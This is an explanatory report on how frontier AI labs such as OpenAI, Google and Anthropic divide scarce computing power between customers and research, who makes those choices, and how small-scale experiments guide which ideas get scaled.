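# Who decides research priorities at AI labs when compute is scarce, and whether those choices can be democratised

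## What is being decided when an AI lab allocates compute?

Compute is the AI industry's word for computing power from specialised chips. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They need compute to test research ideas, produce new models and run the finished ones for customers, and they have less of it than they could use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). So people at each lab choose which work gets chips and which waits. Their choices affect what the next AI systems can do, when those systems arrive and how much their risks are studied. Some people who call to "democratise AI" want a wider group to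 have a say in these choices.

### Training runs, experiments and inference

AI chips are good at multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers at once. Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 as a yardstick. On paper, it can perform nearly 2,000 trillion simple operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute the labs have and what they do with it. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. Anthropic uses all of these.

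A model is a very long list of numbers, and a training run sets them. Thousands of chips process vast amounts of text and other data, often for weeks or months, and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's output. The usual measure of this work is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures work out to 86 million chip-hours and about $130 million, and the high figures to 396 million chip-hours and about $1.2 billion.

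Labs don't want to spend that much on an untested recipe, so researchers first run experiments, mostly smaller training runs. These test whether a new method works, whether a new batch of data helps, or whether something that worked in a small model will still work in a large one. The industry calls experiments that prepare for a big run "derisking runs". Other experiments never lead to a product.

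Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. One answer takes very little compute, but OpenAI has around a billion users, and long tasks for business customers use far more compute than a short chat. Lab staff also need inference, because they test models by running them and increasingly use them to write code.

All of this work uses much the same arithmetic, so one chip can often do any of it. A passage from SpaceX's prospectus, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes this flexibility. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, can use its data centres to train its Grok 5 model or rent out capacity in them. In May 2026 it agreed to rent some to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month.

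The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, though. A big training run needs thousands of them closely linked by very fast connections, while a lab can spread inference across many sites. Software written for one maker's chips needs work before it runs well on another's. Contracts can also limit how a lab uses its compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of the labs' models in their own data centres for their own customers, and Epoch AI points out that a lab may be unable to switch those machines to research. Anthropic has put years of work into this problem. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a layer of software the company built to assign workloads to chips across its various suppliers.

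### Why money is slow to relieve the shortage

Economists call a resource a binding constraint when having more of it would allow more output. If a bakery has plenty of flour but its only oven is full, oven space is the binding constraint, and buying more flour will not produce another loaf.

The labs are currently limited by how quickly they can turn cash into compute, not by a lack of cash. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported that Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and another $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September 2026. Its customers still wanted more than it could serve, but it could not turn the money into working chips by the following month, because data centres have to be built and connected to power, and the machines manufactured and installed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described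 the lag in an October 2026 podcast interview covered by the Indian newspaper Mint: "The compute we have today is a function of decisions I made in 2024." He said it would be "incredibly difficult" to meet a customer's request for capacity in 2027.

The lag also shows in how lenders pay out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy TPU systems for Anthropic's use. Although the money is already committed, the lenders release it only as the equipment arrives, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

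Labs can partly relieve a compute shortage in the short run by paying more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took on $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. The Tribune reported that this was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in one quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the next. Google has also leased short-term capacity. But short-term leases mostly move existing chips from one company to another, so they can help a single lab without easing the industry-wide shortage that Pichai described.

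Labs have to buy compute before they know what demand will be, so ordering far more of it years ahead is risky. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) weighs the cost of idle chips if a lab buys too much against the cost of losing customers to a rival if it buys too little. In remarks reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company planned for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Today's scarcity is therefore partly a result of earlier caution. If executives had ordered more in 2024, they would have more compute to allocate now, but they would have gone under if the demand had not come.

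### Four separate decisions

"Allocating compute" covers at least four decisions, and an argument about who should make them goes wrong quickly if it runs them together.

The largest financial decision is how much compute to buy. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs as far as 2045. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. The arrangement with SpaceX is looser, since either company can end it on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Even so, whoever runs Anthropic in 2035 will have to pay for commitments made by its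 present management.

The lab must next decide how to split its running chips between serving customers and doing research. Anthropic told investors that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it does not disclose how it sets the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Google's cloud business gives up some short-term revenue so that Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, has enough compute. A lab can also change the split without announcing it, by tightening customers' usage limits. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because capacity had not kept up with demand.

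Someone then has to choose which projects get the research share. Suppose a lab sets aside 100,000 chips for research for ninety days, or 216 million chip-hours. One training run at the low end of the GPT-4.5 estimate would use 40% of them, and all other projects would have to share the rest. Those projects include capability research, which aims to make models more capable, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. The opportunity cost of any one project is the value of the best alternative the lab gave up to run it, which nobody can observe because the alternative never ran.

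Last, someone decides which jobs run this week. Approved projects still have to queue, and they can be delayed by an urgent product fix or by a crashed training run that needs its chips for longer than planned. Software schedules many of these jobs automatically, under rules that people wrote. According to CNN Chile's account of Anthropic's filing, the company assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive. This leaves most of the question open, because someone must first decide how to weigh the revenue from a chip-hour of inference against the better or safer model that a chip-hour of research may produce a year later.

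Each decision limits the next one. If a lab's researchers had voted on their priorities in October 2026, they would have been dividing the compute left over after serving customers, from a fleet that executives sized around 2024. A later decision can also undo an earlier one. If a formally approved project sits in the queue for months, whoever controls the queue has in practice overruled whoever approved it. Anyone proposing a more democratic arrangement has to specify which of the four decisions it would apply to.

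### How two labs split their compute

Outsiders know little about how much compute AI labs allocate to different uses. The two best-documented cases are OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the real cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it valued the research compute used in 2024 at $2 billion. The total is then about $6.8 billion, of which about $5 billion, or nearly three quarters, went to research and development.

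The $2 billion estimate assumes two years; assuming three would raise it to $3 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. It is also unknown how OpenAI distinguished "training" from "research". Epoch AI cautions against treating the figures as completely reliable, though it finds the total plausible given OpenAI's revenue and losses.

Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for only a minority of the $5 billion. Even the highest figure for GPT-4.5, $1.2 billion, is less than a quarter of it. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. If that is right, OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on work the public never saw, and its decisions about which experiments to run involved more money than the decision to train any one flagship model. Epoch AI sees the same pattern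 at other labs.

Research has since taken a smaller share of OpenAI's compute. In 2025, roughly half went to research and development and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which again relies on reported figures. The research budget still grew by more than half, to about $8 billion, because reported cloud spending rose to $16.3 billion that year.

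Anthropic's numbers are more reliable, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus faces legal consequences. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's analysis of the accounts, Anthropic disclosed that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, and that its cost of revenue, roughly what it costs to run Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Serving those customers therefore took at most 27% of the compute and infrastructure spending, since cost of revenue can include things other than chips. A year earlier the ceiling was 44%.

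Any more detailed breakdown is an outside estimate. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free access to Claude at no more than $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All compute | About $6.8 billion (Epoch AI's estimate from press reports) | $8.95 billion (disclosed) |
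| Serving paying customers | $1.8 billion for all inference (press reports) | At most $2.38 billion (disclosed as cost of revenue) |
| Free access | Not separate | At most $0.64 billion (Tom's Hardware's estimate) |
| Research, training and internal use | About $5 billion (Epoch AI's estimate) | At least $5.93 billion (Tom's Hardware's estimate) |
| Experiments versus final training runs | Mostly experiments and unreleased models (Epoch AI's estimate) | Not disclosed |

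In both columns, between two thirds and three quarters goes to research, but the columns do not measure quite the same thing. When Amazon or Google serves Claude to its own cloud customers, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts it. When Microsoft served OpenAI's models in the same way in 2024, OpenAI did not pay for the compute, so it is missing from the OpenAI column. Epoch AI thinks the missing compute could be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting it would raise the share that went to customers.

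The 27% also doesn't show how much Anthropic cares about its customers compared with its research. The company had more demand than it could meet, so the figure may reflect a decision to protect research. It may equally reflect cheaper inference, or chips ordered 12 to 18 months earlier on a lower forecast. The accounts show how compute spending was divided, but not how that division was decided. They are also already dated, because Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half.

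OpenAI is the only large lab to have disclosed its computing capacity over time. Measured as electrical power, it was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For the other large labs, even the total has to be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range from 1 million to 2.5 million. The range is wide largely because Google has not disclosed the decision at issue here, which is how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other uses.

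### What "democratise" can mean

Companies, researchers and campaigners often mean different things by "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings. The first is wider use, so that more people can afford and operate AI systems. The second is wider development, so that more people can build or adapt them. The third is wider sharing of the profits. The fourth is wider control over decisions about AI, which the paper calls the democratisation of governance.

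In AI research, "democratisation" often refers to access. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) points to work that treats democratising AI as a matter of affordability, accessibility and fairness. Seger and colleagues warn against equating democratisation with accessibility. The distinction matters for compute because a lab can give a billion people free access, which moves chips to inference, without giving them any say over how many chips go to safety research or which model it trains next.

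The goals can also conflict. They compete directly for compute, since a chip serving free users is not available to an outside researcher who wants to build something. Wider control could even reduce use, because a public with real power over a lab might prefer slower releases, or might want more compute to go to safety research and less to products. Seger and colleagues see this as a reason to put governance first, because someone has to settle the trade-offs between use, development and profits.

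Who decides how a lab uses its chips is a question of governance in this sense. Wider control could take forms other than a vote, and it could cover only some of the four decisions. For instance, a law could require a minimum amount of safety research and leave the purchasing, the product split and the weekly queue to the company's managers.

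## Who makes the decision at each lab?

At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a small number of executives decide how to divide compute, and researchers ask them for a share. The process otherwise varies by lab, and accounts of the same lab differ. Executives describe an orderly process in interviews and company statements, while current and former staff, many speaking anonymously to reporters, describe refusals, sudden changes and senior people who bypass the process.

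### OpenAI

In a 2025 interview that Business Insider covered, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, described how the company allocates compute. He said the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of applications, then Fidji Simo, decide how to split it between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share between projects. A small team moves chips from one project to another day to day.

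Under this arrangement, product leaders have a say in how much compute research gets, but no formal say in which projects get it. A researcher may be refused compute because Altman and the head of applications left research with too little, or because the research leaders preferred someone else's project. The researcher will struggle to tell which, because there are no spare chips in either case.

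Simo has stopped running applications since Brockman spoke. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting in The Verge, writes that Altman is still chief executive but that Brockman runs the company day to day, with duties that grew as other executives left. Brockman is therefore the most likely person to have taken over Simo's part in the top-level split, though this is an inference from his wider role.

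In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, still OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). If Brockman's description still holds, Pachocki helps decide which research gets compute, but not how much compute research receives in total. He could therefore favour different projects if he wanted OpenAI to slow down, but he could not shrink the research budget on his own.

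In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman said that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation".

The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which drew on ten current and former employees, reported that researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Executives often refused requests from people who did not work on large language models, the text-based systems behind ChatGPT, or granted them too little to test the idea. A grant that is too small can be nearly as bad as a refusal, since the researcher gets no clear result to support another request. The teams behind Sora, a video generator, and DALL-E, an image generator, felt neglected. One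 person said life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political".

Seniority did not guarantee access to compute. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had spent seven years at OpenAI, wanted to work on models that keep learning new things without forgetting old ones. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* (2026), people close to him said the company repeatedly refused his requests for more compute, which led to a standoff with Pachocki, who thought the existing language-model approach more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. This account comes from Tworek's side, but it fits the process Brockman described, because Pachocki had authority over the research share and his view prevailed.

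Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He told reporters that long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment" and included "hundreds of bottom-up projects". This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments and unreleased models. But Chen's statement and the complaints from the video and image teams could both be true. If a lab gave 70% of its compute to research and spent 95% of that on language models, only 3.5% of the total would be left for other research. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how it splits research compute between language models and other work.

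Altman also intervenes in ways that Brockman's outline doesn't cover. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 model beat OpenAI's on several tests, he declared a "code red". The Hans India reports that he told teams in a memo to focus on improving ChatGPT and to pause or shelve other projects, including advertising experiments, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse.

A New York Times article from April 2026, republished by DT Next as *High-wire act*, reported that OpenAI spent years pursuing all kinds of AI projects at Altman's urging. Employees often learned of his plans from his social media posts, and some had a private chat, jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where they worked out how to build what he had announced. By spring 2026 he had changed course, and OpenAI had cut projects it considered "side quests", including Sora.

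Brockman explained the leadership's reasoning in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). OpenAI had ranked its possible applications, with a personal assistant and an AI that carries out hard tasks at the top, and did not expect to have enough compute even for those two. This ranking of products also affected research. Once the leadership had dropped video generation, anyone who wanted to do research on video had a much weaker claim to chips. So saying that Altman sets the totals and the scientists choose the projects probably overstates how free the scientists are.

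### Google

Google has more uses for its chips than a company that only builds AI models. It needs them for its search engine and for Google DeepMind's research, and its cloud business rents them to customers. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors", the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg, whose May 2026 article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. The cloud business had a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracted work.

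Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for sending compute to "the most important priorities", and that it balances the needs of current customers against long-term research. Google did not say in the statement who runs the process or how it balances the two.

Sundar Pichai has been more specific, saying that Google's business units draw up long-term plans from their forecasts and existing contracts, but DeepMind's needs come first. In the October 2026 interview that Mint covered, he called paying for enough compute to compete at the frontier "ground zero" for Google. This rule governs the split between research and customers, but does not determine which researchers inside DeepMind benefit.

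Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the lab and reports to Pichai. He is in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and its developer tools, according to two messages to staff that Pichai and Hassabis published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). He can therefore settle some conflicts between research and products within his own organisation, but a conflict with Search or Cloud would in practice have to go to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over day-to-day responsibilities and would advise Kavukcuoglu.

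People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important (*The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, carried by Hindustan Times, October 2026). Brin is not in the reporting line that Pichai announced in August. If the account is right, a project that has passed every official stage can still lose chips to one Brin prefers, and researchers whose projects were turned down can try to interest him in them.

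The Journal did not report how often Brin does this, how much compute he moves or which projects gained. "Sometimes" could mean a few small experiments a year or a large part of the research budget. His choices may be better than the ones he overrides, since a founder with a free hand may rescue a good idea that a committee has ranked too low. But nobody outside the company can tell whether they are, and staff who lose out have no obvious way to contest them.

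The same article reported, again citing people familiar with the matter, that Hassabis had expressed frustration about how little compute went to long-term research. Such research could be short of compute even if DeepMind has first claim on Google's chips. Pichai has promised the compute needed to compete at the frontier, which today mostly means building the next Gemini model. That promise doesn't obviously cover research at DeepMind that might pay off in ten years.

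Noam Shazeer's experience also suggests that even a researcher the company values highly can lose compute. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from his start-up to work on projects including Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut its compute allocation in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he joined OpenAI.

Many ideas from further down the organisation never reach a decision-maker. Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, took photographs of a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. After discussing the problem with colleagues, Dai soon concluded that he couldn't get enough compute to work on it, so he left and founded a company that works on it. A list of refused requests would miss cases like this, where no executive had to turn the researcher down,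 so it would understate how much influence the people at the top have over the research agenda.

Dai also told Bloomberg that Google keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that it runs short when the company is training a large model. In 2024 one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. He said that researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini, because leadership finds those easier to support. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that researchers at leading labs who join the big training run get compute, promotion and a share of the glory, while those who don't may get no chips.

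Both men describe leadership setting a single priority and researchers adjusting their proposals to fit it. By the time Google formally compares two proposals, researchers may already have tailored both to Gemini.

Researchers on the priority project still compete for compute. Ioannis Antonoglou had ample compute when he worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. Later, when he was working on Gemini, he thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its main training run. He left in 2024 to start a company. So even researchers who agree that Gemini should come first can disagree about how to divide its compute, and they have to accept the decision.

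Managers can also use compute to retain researchers. Anna Goldie, a former DeepMind researcher, said that Google offered her more compute to stay instead of founding a company. She left anyway, and said she no longer has to ask "10 layers above me for permission". Her case suggests that Google can sometimes find more compute for a project when it wants to keep the researcher. This gives researchers with outside offers bargaining power that has little to do with the merit of their ideas.

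### Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus does not explain how the company divides its shared pool of compute. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, is chief compute officer and oversees its computing resources, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* (2026). It is unclear from his title whether he can decide between two research projects or only carries out what others have decided.

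Brown's role in buying compute is clearer. In late March 2026 he visited Elon Musk at xAI's offices in California to arrange to rent computing capacity from the company, people familiar with the meeting told the Journal. Demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had grown so quickly that it contributed to frequent outages. Dario Amodei, who like Brown is a co-founder of Anthropic, also called Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, in search of more chips.

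The best account of how Anthropic divides its compute comes from its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. In May 2026 he described daily meetings to allocate compute among developing models, using them inside the company and serving customers, according to the episode notes for *Krishna Rao* (2026), an episode of the investment podcast Invest Like the Best. Anthropic left its method out of its prospectus.

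According to Rao, quoted in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Como cada nova versão do Claude se torna mais barata?* (2026), Anthropic will not let model development fall below a certain level, whatever the short-term pressure. For the rest, Rao said, each team presents its use of compute and defends the share it wants in an open discussion about return on investment.

A team that serves customers can point to this month's revenue, whereas a team developing a new model can offer only a forecast. If they had to compete for all of the compute every day, the team serving customers would have a strong advantage whenever demand was high. The floor reserves some compute for model development, so that daily losses can't reduce its share to nothing.

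Exame's article doesn't give the size of the floor. A floor of 20% would leave most of the pool open to debate, while a floor of 60% would mean that the leadership had already made the main decision before any meeting. The article also doesn't specify who decides when two teams both make a good case. An executive might listen to an open discussion and then choose alone, or the teams might reach an agreement themselves. Rao called the company's culture "collaborative", which could describe either process.

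The floor Rao described protects model development. He did not mention a similar guarantee for safety research, which is harder to justify by return on investment. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the safety figure, which covered a single week. The figure doesn't show whether safety teams asked for 6%, asked for 20% and received less, or had chips they couldn't use.

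Rao was also speaking as the finance chief of a company that sold shares to the public six months later. A researcher who had lost the argument might describe the meetings differently, as happened at OpenAI.

### Meta and xAI

The Journal's reporting on Meta and xAI is about whether to rent compute to a competitor. This is also an allocation decision, because a lab can't run its own experiments on chips it rents out.

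After Amodei approached Meta, the company debated whether to give Anthropic chips and decided not to for now, according to people familiar with the matter. The Journal did not name the people who made the decision.

In May 2026, Musk chose to have SpaceX rent computing capacity to Anthropic. The lease covers more than 300 megawatts, about a sixth of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. The Journal valued the deal at up to $45 billion. By October, Anthropic's prospectus listed commitments to SpaceX of up to $120.5 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. Musk had criticised Anthropic in public, but after meeting its senior team he wrote that he was "impressed" and that "no one set off my evil detector".

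Musk's remark suggests that his personal impression of Anthropic's leaders influenced his decision. He also had commercial reasons, since the rent is large and SpaceX keeps the right to end the lease. His decision strengthened xAI's main rival in coding tools and left xAI's researchers with less compute for their own models while the lease lasts. The episode doesn't show how researchers at xAI or Meta get compute for an experiment.

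### How the labs compare

The three better-documented labs give different answers to the same questions, and the answers rest on evidence of different quality.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research versus customers | Altman and the head of applications (Brockman's 2025 account) | Pichai and other company leaders, with DeepMind first (Pichai's account) | Daily meetings, with a floor for model development (Rao's account) |
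| Which research projects | The chief scientist and head of research (Brockman's 2025 account) | Leaders inside DeepMind, under Kavukcuoglu since August 2026 (inferred from his role) | Teams argue for their shares (Rao's account); who has the last word is undisclosed |
| Interventions from above | Altman's "code red" and the cuts to "side quests" (press reports) | Brin's reshuffling (anonymous sources) | None in Rao's account |

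All three companies say they protect frontier research from the demands of paying customers. Pichai calls it "ground zero", Rao says there is a level they won't go below, and Chen says research gets the majority of compute. The complaints from staff mostly come from people whose work lies outside the flagship language model, or who disagree about how to improve it. A larger research share wouldn't necessarily help them, because the same leaders would divide it according to the same priorities. Efforts to widen control over research therefore need to consider how compute is divided among research projects, as well as between research and customers.

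Across these labs, founders, chief executives and the senior scientists they have appointed make the decisions. Researchers supply ideas and arguments, and at Anthropic they may do so every day, but none of these accounts describes researchers, customers or the public voting on the result or choosing who decides. At Google and OpenAI, a founder's wishes can also change an allocation after others have settled it, so formal rules alone are a poor guide to who controls compute.

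This account of the labs' official processes depends on executives describing their own companies. Brockman, Pichai and Rao know the subject first-hand, but they were also speaking to possible customers, recruits and investors, and had good reason to make the process sound sensible. Brockman's outline also predates a large change in OpenAI's management.

The reports of conflict have the opposite weakness. The Journal's claims about Brin and Hassabis come from an unspecified number of anonymous sources. The Irish Times cited ten sources, but people who lost a dispute over compute have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who won. Dai, Goldie and Antonoglou spoke on the record, which makes their accounts easier to judge, but all three now run start-ups that compete with Google for chips and staff.

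The safest conclusions are those that executives and current or former employees both support. Brockman and the employees who complained agree that a few leaders at OpenAI decide who gets compute. Pichai and the researchers who left Google agree that the company puts work on frontier models first. Brin's reported interventions are plausible, but Google has not confirmed them. The only detailed account of Anthropic so far comes from someone who helps run the company.

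## How do labs choose which research ideas and products to scale?

Leaders at AI labs rank research projects by forecasts of how well they will work at scale. No one knows how much a new method will improve a flagship model until a lab trains one with it, and even the richest lab can afford only a few runs of that size. Researchers therefore test an idea on small models, estimate how it would perform on a large one, and ask for more compute if the estimate looks good. Leaders also have to weigh research against products that need the same chips.

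### From a small test to the final run

Ioannis Antonoglou co-founded the start-up Reflection AI after leaving Google. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail how the company chose which ideas to scale when it built Beam, a language model with about 23 billion active parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for any one piece of text.

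The team started from a baseline recipe, which specified the model's design, the mix of training data and the training settings. It used this recipe to train a series of models, which it called a ladder, ranging from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Each model was trained on the same amount of text per parameter. The team then measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data, and fitted a curve to the results. This curve, called a scaling law, predicts the baseline's loss at any amount of compute.

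To test an idea, researchers retrained the ladder of models with one thing changed. If a changed model used 100 units of compute and the curve shows that the baseline would have needed 120 to reach the same loss, the idea's compute efficiency is 1.2. Reflection treated changes of less than 5% as noise, because two runs of the same recipe differ slightly by chance. It accepted an idea if the gain held across model sizes, training stayed stable and the model did no worse on other tests.

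From time to time the team bundled many proposals and trained the next-largest model with all of them. If that model did as well as the curve predicted, the bundle became the new baseline. Testing ideas together matters because their gains overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several well-known improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. A lab that approved ideas on their individual results alone would greatly overestimate the final model's gains.

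A model twice the size is also trained on twice as much text, so it takes about four times the compute. Reflection trained the full-size Beam on 6,144 chips in under four weeks, which is at most 4.1 million chip-hours. Scaling down from there, a test with 6 billion parameters would take roughly 270,000 chip-hours, and one with half a billion about 1,900. Reflection learned little from anything smaller. A researcher with a modest compute allowance could run plenty of half-billion-parameter tests, but the largest test, at 6 billion, takes as much compute as about 140 of them, and the researcher has to ask somebody for it.

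At OpenAI, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki went through about 300 projects competing for compute every one to two months and ranked them in a spreadsheet, Chen explained in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Even a full forty-hour week would have given them only eight minutes per project, so they presumably relied on what managers told them. Chen said people were "very creative" in making backroom deals for chips. He found it hardest to tell a team that OpenAI couldn't fund its project for now.

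By June 2026 Chen was handing out compute in larger blocks. He told Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that each research organisation within OpenAI put three to five bets on the main roadmap, which received large amounts of compute. Managers also got flexible pools to spend on ideas they believed in. Chen described three areas of work: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment with post-training. If each is one organisation, the roadmap had nine to fifteen bets, compared with 300 projects on the old spreadsheet. A researcher could run a first test of an unusual idea by persuading one manager, but would probably need to get it onto the roadmap to run anything large.

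### How a small test can pick the wrong idea

This way of choosing works well if the idea that wins on small models also wins on big ones, but the winner may change with scale. An invented example compares two recipes, A and B, only on their avoidable error, the part of the loss that more compute can remove. C is compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run.

- Recipe A's avoidable error is 1.0 × C^-0.10.
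- Recipe B's avoidable error is 1.3 × C^-0.15.

B starts out 30% worse, but its error falls faster as compute grows.

| Compute (C) | A's avoidable error | B's avoidable error | Better recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | A |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.92 | A |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.65 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 | B |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 | B |

The curves cross at a C of about 190, where C^0.05 equals 1.3. A would need 2.3 times as much compute to match B at a C of 1,000, and more than seven times as much at 10,000.

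B could easily be rejected on a ladder like Reflection's. If the half-billion test is C = 1, the 6-billion test is C = 144 and the final run is about C = 2,200. B would lose every test, the last by about 1%, even though it would have made a clearly better final model.

So whoever controls the mid-sized tests decides whether anyone notices B. If leaders approve a test at 100 only when an idea has already won at 1, B never gets one. If B does get one, a careful researcher will see that it has almost caught up and can argue for a run at 1,000. Reflection looks at the trend in compute efficiency as well as the level, which would help B's case.

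But leaders have good reason to be wary of that argument. Suppose the researcher has results only at 1 and 100, and by chance B's measured error at 100 is 5% too high. The predicted crossing moves from 190 to about 780, and B's predicted lead at 1,000 shrinks from 8% to 1%, a gain for which few executives would fund a run ten times larger.

The example also assumes that the lab knows how much of the loss is avoidable. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however much compute a lab uses, and researchers have to estimate this floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to independent sets of small training runs. The curves agreed near the trained sizes but diverged at larger ones, because their estimates of the floor varied widely.

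Lourie and colleagues met the same problem when they compared two real designs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, include steps that keep the numbers inside them within a steady range. Designers can put these steps before each layer's main calculation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm scaled better across the sizes tested, but the same data supported two forecasts for very large models. Post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger size if the two designs could have different floors, while pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The researchers recommended pre-norm, partly because it was easier to get working.

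It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* documents one method's lead growing with scale, but not a weaker method overtaking a stronger one. Transformers used compute about 8 times as efficiently as an older design, the LSTM, at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficiently at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues say some methods might look worse at small scale and better at large scale, but they don't demonstrate an example, and their own models had at most 29 million parameters.

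Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success, provides more direct evidence. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that some methods that looked better on small budgets were worse when extrapolated to large ones. The study also gives some reason to trust extrapolation. The researchers compared methods in runs of up to 16,000 chip-hours, and a later run of 100,000 chip-hours closely followed the curve they had predicted. However, that was a sixfold jump, while the jump from the top of Reflection's ladder to the final Beam run was about fifteenfold.

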